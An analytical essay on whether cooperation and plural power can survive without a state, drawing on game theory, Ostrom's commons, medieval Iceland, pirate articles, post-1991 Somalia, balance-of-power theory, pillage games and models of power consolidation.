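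A penalty that falls on the offender alone avoids this, but the herder who confronts the offender risks a fight, while all ten share the benefit. Each would prefer somebody else to do it, so punishment is itself a problem of cooperation. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) found that people punish more than this reasoning implies. In its experiment, students in groups of four that never met again could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Most did so at least once, usually to punish people who had contributed little to a common fund, and contributions rose. But *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which reports a similar experiment in sixteen cities, found that many participants in some cities punished people who had contributed generously. Punishment supports cooperation only if people broadly agree on who deserves it.

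Exclusion is often the easiest penalty to impose, because refusing to deal with a known cheat also protects whoever refuses. In *Anarchy Unbound*, an online debate about self-government, the economist Bruce Benson argues in response to Leeson that exclusion can keep a whole society stable. People accused of theft would face an arbitrator, and those who refused a trial or would not pay compensation would be cast out long before they could gather enough followers to rule the rest. All of this is easier in small groups, because members see more of what the others do and each bears a larger share of the harm when a rule lapses.

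David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) proposes paying specialists to punish. People would subscribe to competing protection agencies, and when customers of two agencies quarrelled, the agencies would usually bargain because fighting is expensive. Friedman thought customers' willingness to pay would determine the laws, whether or not those laws were libertarian. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that one agency would become dominant and turn into a minimal state. According to Powell and Stringham, the economist Warren Samuels thought the agencies would amount to governments anyway. Samuels's objection is hard to answer for customers with only one agency nearby.

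### Taylor's charge against the state

Hobbes took people's distrust of one another as given and proposed the state as a remedy, but Taylor argued that the state causes part of this distrust. When officials settle disputes and organise common works, neighbours have less need to rely on one another, so they learn less about whom to trust and get less practice in dealing with those who cheat. Taylor also thought that people become more willing to help without payment as they do it more, and less willing as they do it less. People who have long lived under a state may therefore behave badly when it disappears, and seem to prove Hobbes right. In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), Taylor compared the state to an addictive drug. The economist Anthony de Jasay makes the related argument that government crowds out order that would exist without it.

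Some small-scale evidence supports the mechanism. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped it. Apparently, parents had felt an obligation to the staff to arrive on time, and the fine replaced that obligation with a fee.

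But the effect of a fine at a day-care centre is weak evidence for the effect of a state over generations. Surveys find some of the world's highest levels of trust between strangers in Scandinavia, where governments are large, so a state does not always weaken trust. Taylor's argument probably applies better to governments that take over what communities were already doing well. It is also awkward for anarchists, because if people have lost the habits of cooperation, abolishing the state will not restore them at once, and the years just after its collapse may be the worst.

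### Ostrom's commons

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for at least a hundred years, and in some cases more than a thousand. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade farmers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to do an unpopular job. Irrigators near Valencia in Spain wrote down their rules in 1435, and their successors still settled water disputes at a weekly court of elected farmers. In some Japanese villages, guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules of the common forest.

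From these cases and others that had failed, Ostrom drew eight "design principles".

| Design principle | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Users know whom to watch, and outsiders cannot take the benefit |
| Rules that fit local conditions | What people take bears some relation to what they put in |
| Users can help change the rules | Rules stay workable |
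| Monitors are users or answer to them | Cheating comes to light |
| Penalties start small and increase | A mistake does not start a feud |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Users can agree on who broke a rule |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Officials do not overturn local decisions |
| Small groups nest inside larger ones | Larger systems keep some advantages of small ones |

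Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's principles. This makes the commons the best-documented case for self-organised order, but not a case of pure anarchy, because the Swiss and Spanish farmers lived under lords, kings and later modern states. The seventh principle also presupposes a government. The farmers rarely needed a government to enforce their water and grazing rules, but it may have kept armed outsiders away. Ostrom also looked for institutions that had lasted, so her cases can show how users succeed, but not how often they do.

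### Iceland and its chieftains

Medieval Iceland had less government than this. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticises how modern anarchists use the example, but still calls Iceland from the late ninth century to the mid-thirteenth a pre-state society where making, judging and enforcing law were "private".

From about 930 the island's chieftains met each summer at the Althing, an assembly with a law-making council and courts. The island had no king, army or police force. A free farmer chose which chieftain to follow and could switch to another, and chieftains could sell their position. Whoever won a lawsuit had to collect the compensation without official help. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare the loser an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), David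 Friedman pointed out that victims too weak to enforce a claim could also transfer it to somebody stronger. This gave powerful people a reason to pursue those who harmed the weak.

Iceland still had some central institutions and lacked only an executive. One body of law covered the whole island, fixed the number of chieftaincies, and required every householder to follow a chieftain. The arrangement lasted for about three centuries, far longer than a Hobbesian would predict. Friedman estimates that even in the violent final half-century, Icelanders killed one another at about the American murder rate of the 1970s.

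But by the early thirteenth century a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, and their rivalry had grown into civil war. A farmer's right to change chieftains meant little once one family controlled the whole district. This is hard to reconcile with Benson's expectation that the group would cast out ambitious members before they could take over. Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, dates the country's absorption into the Norwegian kingdom to 1262–1264. Pressure from the Norwegian king makes it hard to know how the order would have ended by itself. There is also no similar island with a government to compare Iceland with, and distance from Europe protected it from invasion for most of the period.

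### Pirate crews

Pirates of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could not ask a court to enforce their agreements. Leeson describes how each crew drew up written articles before a voyage. These set out how the loot would be divided, prohibited theft and provided compensation for injured men. Everyone had to consent before the ship sailed, and anyone who disliked the terms could leave. The crew elected a captain and a quartermaster. The quartermaster punished offences and shared out the goods, so that the captain could not use these powers to rob the crew.

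Leeson says that the system worked extremely well and that pirates rarely fought one another, but the essay gives no figures. Life on board was not strictly anarchic, because the quartermaster could punish anyone on the ship. But the crews created this authority themselves, with nobody above them to guarantee it, which shows that a government can be founded without a conqueror. They were also small groups of volunteers who shared a single aim. Their articles protected only the pirates themselves, not the crews of the ships they attacked, who had no vote.

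### Somalia before and after 1991

The most ambitious comparison covers a whole country, Somalia, where Mohamed Siad Barre's dictatorship fell in January 1991 and no central government succeeded in replacing it for many years. In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) compared every development indicator available for both the last years of the dictatorship and the early 2000s. Of the 18, 14 improved, two got worse, one was unchanged, and Leeson left one, income per head, undecided.

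| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
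| Income per head, adjusted for prices | $836 | $600 |

Leeson argues that the earlier income figure is too high. Managers of state firms exaggerated their output, much of what they produced was military equipment, and foreign aid made up 58% of national income in the mid-1980s, compared with 9% later. Aid had also paid for nearly all education. These are reasonable points, but some of the other figures are just as doubtful. The reported proportion of babies with low birth weight fell from 16% to 0.3%. The second figure is far below the rate in any rich country and is almost certainly an error.

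The choice of dates also favours anarchy. Civil war began in the north in 1988, so the earlier period includes years when the state was already falling apart. The comparison leaves out the first years after the collapse, when war and drought killed about 300,000 people. Leeson acknowledges the omission, but anyone deciding whether to do without a government would have to count the transition, which is when the most trouble should be expected if Taylor is right.

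Among Somalia's neighbours, life expectancy fell by about 15% in both Kenya and Djibouti between about 1990 and 2005, but rose by 9% in Ethiopia. In Somalia it rose by 5%. Ethiopia, which had a government throughout, also made more progress than Somalia on infant mortality and sanitation. *Somalia after state collapse*, by Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, makes a wider comparison and finds that Somalia's economic performance improved relative to other African countries. An opinion article on the Somali news site Hiiraan (2006) ranks Somalia against other African countries, placing it in the bottom half on all seven measures available for 1990 but in the top half on six of thirteen in 2005. Some of this apparent progress may come from measures that were unavailable for 1990.

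Somalia was not entirely without authority, since Somaliland and Puntland, in the north, had their own governments. The national averages include both regions. Leeson regards them as barely states because they raised little tax and relied mostly on the same customary law as the south. Somaliland had much better access to water and sanitation than Somalia as a whole, but higher maternal mortality. Money from Somalis abroad also helped, though Leeson points out that Barre's government had obstructed such payments.

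Leeson concludes only that a sufficiently predatory government can be worse than none, and these objections do not refute that. The relative peace ended after an alliance of Islamic courts gained control of Mogadishu in 2006 and an internationally backed transitional government went to war with it. Leeson blames the attempt to restore a state. But the courts had also been extending their control, so the Somali order was already having trouble containing groups that wanted to rule it.

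### Strangers, the strong and the untraceable

Replying to Leeson, the economist Dani Rodrik accepts that self-enforcing agreements can work but objects that they "do not scale up". He cites Ostrom's own finding that users manage a commons well only when its limits are clear and its membership is fixed, and asks whether pirate articles would have survived among millions of pirates who could change ships in mid-voyage. He also quotes the economist Avinash Dixit, who explains that dealing through personal networks takes little effort at first, but each additional partner is less well connected and harder to inform about or punish. A legal system is expensive to set up but makes it easier to deal with strangers. In the model above, k falls as the group grows unless somebody spends resources to keep it high.

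Rodrik adds that richer countries have larger public sectors. This is weak evidence, because wealth may also lead to government spending. His better point is that no society has become prosperous without a state. Leeson offers international trade as a counterexample, since it flourishes without a world government. But traders can often get an arbitrator's decision enforced in a national court, so this trade does not rest on reputation alone.

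Great inequality can also make punishment ineffective. A boycott cannot discipline someone strong enough to take what the boycotters refuse to sell. Even a strong agent that never steals may have little to lose when others stop cooperating. If mutual defection gives it 2.5 instead of 1, the discount factor needed to keep it cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if mutual defection gives it 3, no punishment of this kind will work. The economist J. Patrick Gunning illustrated this in the 1970s with a pygmy and a giant, who could not make a contract without a "super-giant" to enforce it.

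Leeson replies with a case from nineteenth-century Angola, where armed middlemen travelled inland to collect goods for export and could easily have robbed the villagers who produced them. The villagers kept no stock, so middlemen who made the journey could either go home with nothing or pay in advance for goods to collect later. Once they had paid, they needed the villagers alive and able to work, and had a reason to protect them from other bandits. This ingenious solution works only if the strong cannot seize the producers and force them to work. Benson, who is more hostile to the state than Leeson, concedes that productive farmers have often paid tribute to invaders because resisting would have left them worse off. He expects this to happen less where wealth is mobile and its owners can flee.

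The ability to leave protects cheats as well as victims. Someone who can rob a partner and return under a new name faces a k of zero. A community can respond by making newcomers pay an entry cost, such as a deposit or a long period of poorly paid work. With the payoffs used here, that cost must be at least 2/δ, or about 2.2 when δ is 0.9. Honest newcomers must pay it too, which takes most of what they would earn from their first round of cooperation.

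Reputation is even harder to rely on when an agent can copy itself, as a computer program can. The copies can vouch for one another, and excluding one achieves little if the rest keep what it gained. A group would have to trace the copies to a common owner, or hold each copy responsible for what the others do.

Retaliation also fails to deter cheating when a single gain is so large that future losses cannot outweigh it. When δ is 0.9, losing 2 in every later round is equivalent to losing 18 now, so a miner who would otherwise get 3 tonight will cheat for anything above 21. Raising δ to 0.99 raises the limit to 201, but some gains are larger than that. If the cheater destroys the victims or becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else, there are no later losses, as in the two-period war that patient rivals preferred to peace. The others therefore have to prevent such an act by noticing the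 preparations and joining forces while they are still strong enough to stop it.

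## The view that rival powers hold one another in balance

Balance-of-power theorists expect weaker agents to join forces against anyone who comes close to dominating them. Each agent only has to see that a rival strong enough to destroy its neighbour now could later destroy it too. The agents don't need to trust one another or have a good record of keeping agreements. If enough of them see the danger in time, several independent powers survive, even if none cares about the others.

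### Waltz's argument from structure

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists, the scholars who explain world politics by power and interest, had often traced war to a human lust for power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argues that this desire alone does not explain war and adds the effects of structure, mainly that states have no ruler above them and differ in strength. He assumes only that states want to survive. A state that fails to protect itself cannot count on rescue, so each state watches the power of the others, and states that neglect this suffer for it. Waltz compares this to a market, where firms that ignore their costs go bankrupt whatever their owners want.

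A state that fears a stronger one can build up its own forces, find allies, or join the stronger side (bandwagoning). Waltz expects bandwagoning to be rare among great powers, because a state that helps a conqueror win may have nobody left to protect it from the conqueror. In a party leadership contest, by contrast, politicians often rally to whoever is winning, because the losers keep their seats and may even get jobs.

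States sometimes bandwagon, or join the stronger side. In June 1940, when France was already losing, Italy entered the Second World War on Germany's side, hoping to share the spoils. A weak state that cannot change the result may also get better terms by submitting early. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled the choice between balancing, bandwagoning and waiting in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and found no general tendency to balance.

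Waiting is tempting because somebody else may stop the aggressor. Suppose each of an aggressor's neighbours will lose 30 unless one of them stops it, and any one neighbour can do so by giving up 20. Each would rather give up 20 than lose 30, but would most like another to act. If they cannot agree on who should act, then in the equilibrium where all behave alike, each holds back at random, just often enough that the chance of nobody else acting is ⅔. A neighbour that waits then loses 30 × ⅔ = 20 on average, the same as if it acted. The chance that nobody acts is 44% with two neighbours and 60% with five, so adding possible defenders makes a defence less likely.

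Waltz thinks a world of two great powers is safer than a world of several, partly because neither of the two can rely on another state to check its rival. But two is also the smallest number of powers a plural system can have.

Waltz's theory concerns the survival of great powers more than peace between them. He points out that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and the Second on the failure of some states to combine against an existing alliance. A theorist who accepts both explanations can account for a war whether or not a balance existed, so wars alone are a poor test of the theory. The behaviour of states after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 is a better test. No coalition formed against the United States. Waltz replied in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that states still lived under anarchy and that a new balance would eventually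 form. He said the theory could not predict when, which makes this prediction very hard to refute.

### Mearsheimer's case for seeking dominance

John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from premises similar to Waltz's. Great powers can always hurt one another and can never be certain of one another's intentions. Waltz thinks a sensible state stops when it has enough power, because seeking more provokes others to unite against it. Mearsheimer applies Hobbes's idea of "anticipation" to states. He argues that no state can know how much power is enough, so each should take more whenever it can do so without losing too much, and that a state is safest when it dominates all the others.

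Mearsheimer thinks the best a state can realistically do is to dominate its own region, as the United States has done, rather than the world. Rivals resist, and armies have great difficulty crossing oceans to conquer other great powers. If he is right, whether several powers survive depends on geography as well as on balancing, and agents that can easily reach one another have less protection.

Arguments of this kind often rely on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Scholars often illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma or with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models and that a security dilemma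 need not have the consequences that people ascribe to it. In the simplest form of these games, two players each choose once, at the same moment, whereas states can take a small step, watch the response and reverse course. The two-player versions also leave out third parties who could come to the victim's aid, and balance-of-power theory relies on such aid.

In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) modelled systems with many players. He found that constant-sum systems, in which whatever one state gains the others lose, can be stable with two, three, four or five states, and that conflict promotes their stability. If one state's growth always comes at the expense of others, they have a reason to stop it, whereas states that can all benefit from a rival's growth may let it become too strong.

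### Bull's society of states and Wendt's friends and enemies

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued that fear is not all that guides states, and that they form a society when they recognise some common interests and accept common rules, even though nobody rules them. All states want some limit on violence, some assurance that others will keep their promises, and some security in what they possess. They therefore exchange ambassadors, sign treaties and appeal to international law, and they usually obey the rules even when they are fighting over something else.

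Bull counts the balance of power among the institutions of this society. A balance can arise by accident, but states can also pursue one deliberately. The treaties of Utrecht, which helped to end a war over the Spanish throne in 1713, named a balance of power as an aim. If states accept a duty to oppose any would-be conqueror, they could be less tempted to wait for others to act, because a state that stays out has to explain itself to its allies. Bull also thought that international law depends on a balance, since a state that dominated all the others could ignore the law. The rules are therefore least reliable when one power has nearly won and the other states most need them.

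Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, goes further and denies that anarchy by itself makes states compete. We cannot tell from Waltz's description of structure whether two states will be friends or enemies, or recognise each other's sovereignty. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. British missiles worried Americans less than Soviet missiles did. Wendt concludes that self-help, relying only on oneself for security, is an institution states created through their dealings with one another. If they had treated one another differently from the start, they might have created a different one.

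Anarchy still matters in this account because it leaves nobody to prevent an attack, but something else, such as a state's domestic politics, has to cause the attack. Wendt accepts that a single predatory state can then force its neighbours to defend themselves and teach them to expect the worst.

In a reply with the same main title, Fiammenghi calls Wendt's slogan true only "in a trivial sense". If every state were peaceful and refused to compete for power, competition would end. But each state must also know that the others are peaceful. In the earlier example of peaceful strangers, slightly more than one attacker in seven was enough to make everybody strike first. Canada's confidence in the United States suggests that states can know this, but that confidence rests on a long history that new neighbours would not have.

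Wendt's argument does improve the theory of balancing. He cites the political scientist Stephen Walt, who holds that states balance against threats rather than against power itself. This could explain why so many strong states stayed allied with the United States after 1991. It also means an agent could gather overwhelming power without provoking a coalition against it, if it seemed friendly until the others could no longer stop it.

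### Survival with and without losses

Niou and Ordeshook (1990) asked in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* whether a balance of power could protect every state even if states had no common rules or friendships. In their model, each state has some amount of a resource that it can divide and transfer. It wants as much of this resource as possible, and the same resource determines whether it can defeat its enemies.

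They distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has "system stability" if no state is eliminated, and "resource stability" if no state loses any resources. An example with three agents, A, B and C, who hold 100 units in total, shows the difference. A side with more than half the units can defeat the rest, and no agent joins an attack that will lead to its own elimination.

| Holdings of A, B and C | Who can win a war | Result |
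|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | Any two against the third | All survive, but somebody may lose resources |
| 50, 30, 20 | A with either of the others | All survive and keep what they have |
| 60, 25, 15 | A alone | A can take everything |

In the first case, suppose A and B plan to destroy C and divide its 25 units so that each ends up with 50. Neither would let the other have more, because an agent with more than 50 could take everything. C can save itself by giving A 10 units. A then has the 50 units it would have had after the attack, so it no longer needs to attack. The holdings become 50, 35 and 15. C survives but loses 10 units, so the original system was stable in the first sense but not in the second.

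When A has exactly 50 units, B and C together can match it but not defeat it. A and B could easily defeat C, but A would join B only if it gained something, and any gain would put A above 50 and leave B unable to resist it. B therefore refuses, and C keeps its 20 units. In the third case, A needs no partners, and B and C cannot stop it even if they cooperate perfectly.

Small agents may not have this protection. Suppose four agents hold 40, 35, 20 and 5. The agent with 5 can never turn a losing side into a winning one, and even all its resources would not bring any other agent to 50. The others don't need its help, so they can divide its resources without upsetting the balance among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar between 1772 and 1795, when they partitioned Poland and used its territory to compensate one another, though Poland was much larger than the small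 agent in this example.

Niou and Ordeshook claim only that a balance of power ensures sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the "frictionless planes" of introductory physics. That is enough to refute the claim that anarchy always destroys plurality, but not to show how closely any real system resembles the model.

Survival does not imply peace either. The usual argument that rivals prefer a settlement because war is destructive assumes two sides. Gallop (2016) shows that war can be an equilibrium when three parties bargain. Suppose three agents are dividing 100 units, any two can defeat the third, and a war would destroy 20. A settlement has to give each pair at least 80 to keep it from attacking, so the three pairs together need 240. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so the shares would have to add up to 120, but only 100 units exist. No settlement can satisfy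 every pair unless war would destroy at least a third of the total. With less destruction than that, a pair may still hold back if its members fear what they might do to each other after winning.

### Pillage games

The economist James Jordan studied a similar problem in games where wealth is the only source of power. In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2001), he assumes that any coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. Under this rule, a division can last if one agent holds exactly half, as in the case of 50, 30 and 20 above.

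*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) changes the rule so that a coalition can rob any weaker coalition, with certainty and without losing anything, while others stand by. This puts weak agents in more danger. If A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units, B can now rob C. A has no reason to interfere, because it keeps its 50 units either way and B will be no stronger than A afterwards.

A division of 50, 25 and 25 can last, however. If C stands aside, A can rob B, raise its wealth to 75, and then rob C as well. C foresees this and defends B, although it may care nothing for B. Together B and C have 50 units, the same as A, and an attacker must be strictly stronger than its victims, so neither side can rob the other. A cannot bribe C to join it either, because any gain for A would put it above 50 and leave C as the next victim.

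Jordan uses a solution called a stable set, which is a collection of divisions. No act of pillage can turn one division in the set into another in the set, but a single act can turn any division outside the set into one inside it. When the power of a coalition equals its total wealth, the stable set consists of all divisions in which each agent has either nothing or a share of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. With three agents and 100 units, these are the divisions 100–0–0, 50–50–0 and 50–25–25, in any order.

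One agent owning everything is just as stable as a balance of power. A balance can also form when some agents eliminate another. If three agents have a third each, any two can rob the third and end up with half each, and then neither can rob the other. Four agents with a quarter each are safer, because if two attack a third, the fourth can see that it will be next and joins the defence.

Small changes can upset these balances. Suppose growth or bad luck turns 50–25–25 into 51–25–24. A can now rob both of the others. If the holdings instead become 49–26–25, A and B can rob C and end up with 50 each. The three-way balance is therefore an equilibrium that lacks dynamic stability. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, C could survive the second change by giving A a single unit. Being able to make concessions therefore helps preserve plurality, if the weaker agent can measure power precisely enough to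 avoid giving too much.

The result also depends on what makes a coalition strong. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, compare several definitions of power. If numbers matter so much that any two agents can defeat any one, the only stable divisions among three agents give half each to two of them and nothing to the third. The richest agent in a division of 50–25–25 is then no longer safe, because the two poorer ones can take everything it has. Under another of Jordan's definitions, which multiplies the effect of numbers by the effect of wealth, no stable set exists.

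Both kinds of model assume that the stronger side always wins, which corresponds to an extremely high decisiveness m in the contest success function. Luck would make a balance less fragile, because uncertainty about who would win gives the others some time to respond to a rising power. When m is 1, an agent with 51 units that attacks everyone else has a 51% chance of winning all 100. It would risk losing everything, and on average it would end up with no more than the 51 units it already has, or less if the war destroys anything. When m is 3 and a war destroys a fifth of the total, an attack increases an agent's expected holdings only if it has more than about 58 units.

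### First strikes

The third agent in Jordan's game can protect the second only if it arrives before the fight is over. An attacker that can strike each victim separately never has to face a coalition. If A can seize B's 25 units in a surprise attack, for example, C is left facing an opponent with 75 units, and its foresight is useless.

*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) examines part of this problem by placing agents in different regions and letting them combine their power only when they are in the same region. A 60–20–20 division of wealth can belong to a stable set if the two weaker agents are in different regions. Jung considers this implausible, since the strongest agent could still rob them one after the other. With four agents and two regions, no stable set exists. But if all the agents can foresee how events will unfold, the stable divisions of wealth are the same with or without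 distance. In that version, victims who are strong enough to win together have time to gather, which a surprise attack would not give them.

Allies who have time to gather still need to arm. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) finds that a defensive strategy works well for allies who choose their arms collectively and move second, while an offensive strategy works well for allies who arm separately and strike first. This points to a difficulty for balancing coalitions. They usually form in response to somebody else's move, so they need to decide on arms jointly, but under anarchy nobody can make each member pay its share.

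The danger is smaller when an agent can retaliate after losing the first exchange. For this reason, Waltz thought that nuclear weapons made war between the states that have them very unlikely. A state whose missiles can survive an attack can deter a much stronger enemy without waiting for allies. When a single attack can leave a rival unable to retaliate, the other agents may have to act before they are certain that an attack is coming.

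## The view that one agent or coalition ends up in control

Some theorists accept that rivals can check one another for a time but expect anarchy to end with a single power in control. In most of their accounts, that power can emerge without conquest because customers want reliable protection, firms want higher profits, or weaker rivals no longer gain from competing.

### Nozick's dominant agency

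Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts with people who have rights but no government. Anyone may punish a violation of those rights, but people judge their own cases badly and are often too weak to enforce a judgment. They therefore form groups to protect each other, and later pay specialised agencies for protection, much as David Friedman proposed.

Sooner or later, customers of two agencies quarrel and the agencies reach opposite verdicts. If the agencies fight, one may keep winning, and the loser's customers then switch to the winner. Or each may win near its own base and lose elsewhere, so people either move closer to their agency's base or sign up with the agency that is strong where they live. If the two are evenly matched everywhere, they eventually agree to let a third party decide such cases because fighting is expensive. The two agencies then remain separate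 but are subject to the same court. In each case, nearly everyone in a given territory ends up under the same final authority.

The argument depends on the fact that an agency's protection, unlike most goods, gets worse when a rival's gets better. An agency that loses most of its fights offers little protection, so a small lead attracts customers, and their fees increase the lead. How far this goes depends on decisiveness, as it did for rivals fighting over land. If a weaker agency won nearly as often as a stronger one, its customers would have little reason to leave.

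The dominant agency is not yet a state, because some people have not joined it and still enforce their own rights, perhaps by methods that often punish the innocent. Nozick argues that the agency may forbid them to use such methods on its customers but must then compensate them, which it can do by protecting them too. Once it does, it has a monopoly on force and protects everyone in the territory, so it has become a minimal state without anyone planning it.

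This last step is weaker as a prediction than the earlier ones. Self-interest may explain why one agency comes to dominate, but only a moral principle requires it to compensate the people it has disarmed, and an agency could ignore that principle.

### Agencies that can cooperate can also collude

Friedman expected agencies to bargain instead of fighting. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, argues that this makes a monopoly more likely. A supermarket can serve its customers without its rivals' cooperation, but an agency is of little use if other agencies ignore its decisions, so agencies need agreements with one another. They also need a way to deal with outlaws, such as an agency that attracts criminals by promising never to hand them over. They can attack an outlaw or refuse to recognise its rulings, but they can do the same to an honest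 agency that charges less than the agreed price. Once they had shut out newcomers and price-cutters, the cooperating agencies could divide up the territory and levy taxes.

Suppose that protecting a customer costs an agency 60 a month, the established agencies have agreed to charge 100, and a newcomer charges 80. If the established agencies recognise the newcomer's rulings, a customer who switches saves 20 a month. If they refuse, and unsettled disputes cost each of the newcomer's customers 50 a month on average, a customer who switches is 30 a month worse off, and the newcomer fails.

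The main dispute is over whether the agencies would all refuse. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan 1993) credits Cowen with a powerful reason for a claim that earlier critics had barely tried to justify. But Caplan and Edward Stringham later argued, in a 2004 article summarised by Powell and Stringham, that boycotting a cheat and fixing prices are different problems. Each agency has its own reason to shun a cheat, but an agency that keeps to a cartel's price gives up customers it could win by charging less. In nineteenth-century America, banks formed clearinghouses that checked members' solvency but never managed to fix interest rates.

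The banks are an imperfect comparison because they could not send armed men to a competitor that stopped cooperating. Cowen and Daniel Sutter replied in 2005 that agencies may give in to a coercive rival instead of defending their customers, and that members of a valuable network can refuse entry to anyone who rejects their rules. In the example above, refusing to recognise the newcomer does the members little harm while it has 1% of the market, since disputes with its customers are rare. If it had 30%, the refusal would hurt the members' own customers, and some members would probably give in. A cartel is therefore hard to break once it exists, but it may never form if several large agencies are competing from the start.

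Friedman also expected there to be many agencies, which would make collusion harder. Cowen answers that only the number of independent sources of final judgment matters, since a modern country has many police forces but one government. He adds that if the agencies were too numerous to collude, they would also be too numerous to punish outlaws. This follows only if the two tasks are equally difficult, which Caplan and Stringham deny.

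Customers may also be unable to leave their protection agency. Sutter modelled agencies that are stronger than their customers and can stop them from switching, which removes the main restraint on prices and abuse. Stringham suggested that a landlord could provide law enforcement to tenants, because mistreating them would reduce the rent the landlord could charge. Leeson objected that once the tenants had moved in, an armed landlord could extort money from them.

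### Holcombe's case that government is inevitable

In *Government: Unnecessary but Inevitable* (2004), the economist Randall Holcombe argued that people can provide public goods without a government but cannot prevent one from forming. In his view, the strong will rule the weak, either because a protection agency turns into a government or because an outside state invades. He advised people to create a government "preemptively", because one they design themselves may be less predatory than one outsiders would impose. Block, who quotes this advice in *Governmental Inevitability*, accepts that government is unnecessary but denies that it is inevitable.

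Leeson and Stringham (2005), in *Is Government Inevitable?*, reply that the same argument rules out limited government. If the strong always take what they can, nothing will stop the officials of a limited government from removing its limits. If public opinion can restrain those officials, it could also restrain protection agencies. In a reply with the same title, Holcombe says that a stateless society would require a change of ideology that there is no sign of.

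Leeson and Stringham's reply weakens Holcombe's advice more than his prediction, because if nothing can restrain the strong, the result is still a government, though a worse one. Public opinion is also more useful for restraining one state than many agencies, since citizens can recognise a breach of the state's constitution and respond together, while the agencies' customers may disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule.

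### Papazyan's model

None of these arguments gives the group size or cost of power at which one agent or a few take over. Papazyan (2025) derives such conditions in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*. The paper tries to explain what the sociologist Robert Michels called the iron law of oligarchy in 1911, the claim that a few people end up with power in any large organisation.

The model has N family lines, which could equally stand for interest groups or factions. Power is an asset such as weapons, money for lobbying or political connections. It decays without upkeep, and building it quickly costs disproportionately more than building it slowly. In every period each agent inherits its predecessor's power and decides how much to add. The agents then compete for one unit of resources, and an agent with power xᵢ wins with probability

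pᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))

Here λ measures how strongly power affects the result. This is Hirshleifer's difference formula, so even an agent with no power has a small chance. Differentiating it shows that a little more power raises an agent's chance at the rate

λp(1 − p)

This rate is largest when p is ½ and small when p is close to 0 or 1. Two evenly matched agents therefore have the strongest reason to build up power, and neither gets ahead. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. An agent far ahead or far behind gains little from more power. This is called the discouragement effect. If three agents have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, the rate is 0.25λ for the leader and 0.19λ for each of the others, so the leader tends to pull away.

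With three agents, the outcome depends on how their power compares at the start. If all three start close together, they race one another up to the maximum level of power and stay equal. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up and let their power decay. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, those two race each other while the third drops out, which produces an oligarchy.

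The number of agents matters because N equal agents each have a chance of only 1/N. Equality at full power lasts only if the gain from upkeep exceeds its cost:

λ(N − 1)/N² > c

where c is the marginal cost of keeping power at the maximum. In one of Papazyan's simulations λ is 4, the maximum level of power is 1 and c is 0.3. The table applies the formulas to these numbers. An agent maintains full power only where the figure is above 0.3.

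| Number of agents | Gain from upkeep if all have full power | Gain from upkeep if one has full power and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

When all agents have full power, they stay equal if there are twelve or fewer. With thirteen, the equality fails even if nobody attacks it. Each agent then has so many equally strong competitors that more power barely improves its chances, so it stops maintaining its power.

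A dictator keeps more power when it has more subjects. With one powerless subject, the dictator is so far ahead that full power is wasteful, so it lets its power decay to about 0.6. Each additional subject has a small chance of winning, and these chances add up. The dictator therefore keeps about 0.95 with four subjects, and does best by keeping the maximum with nine.

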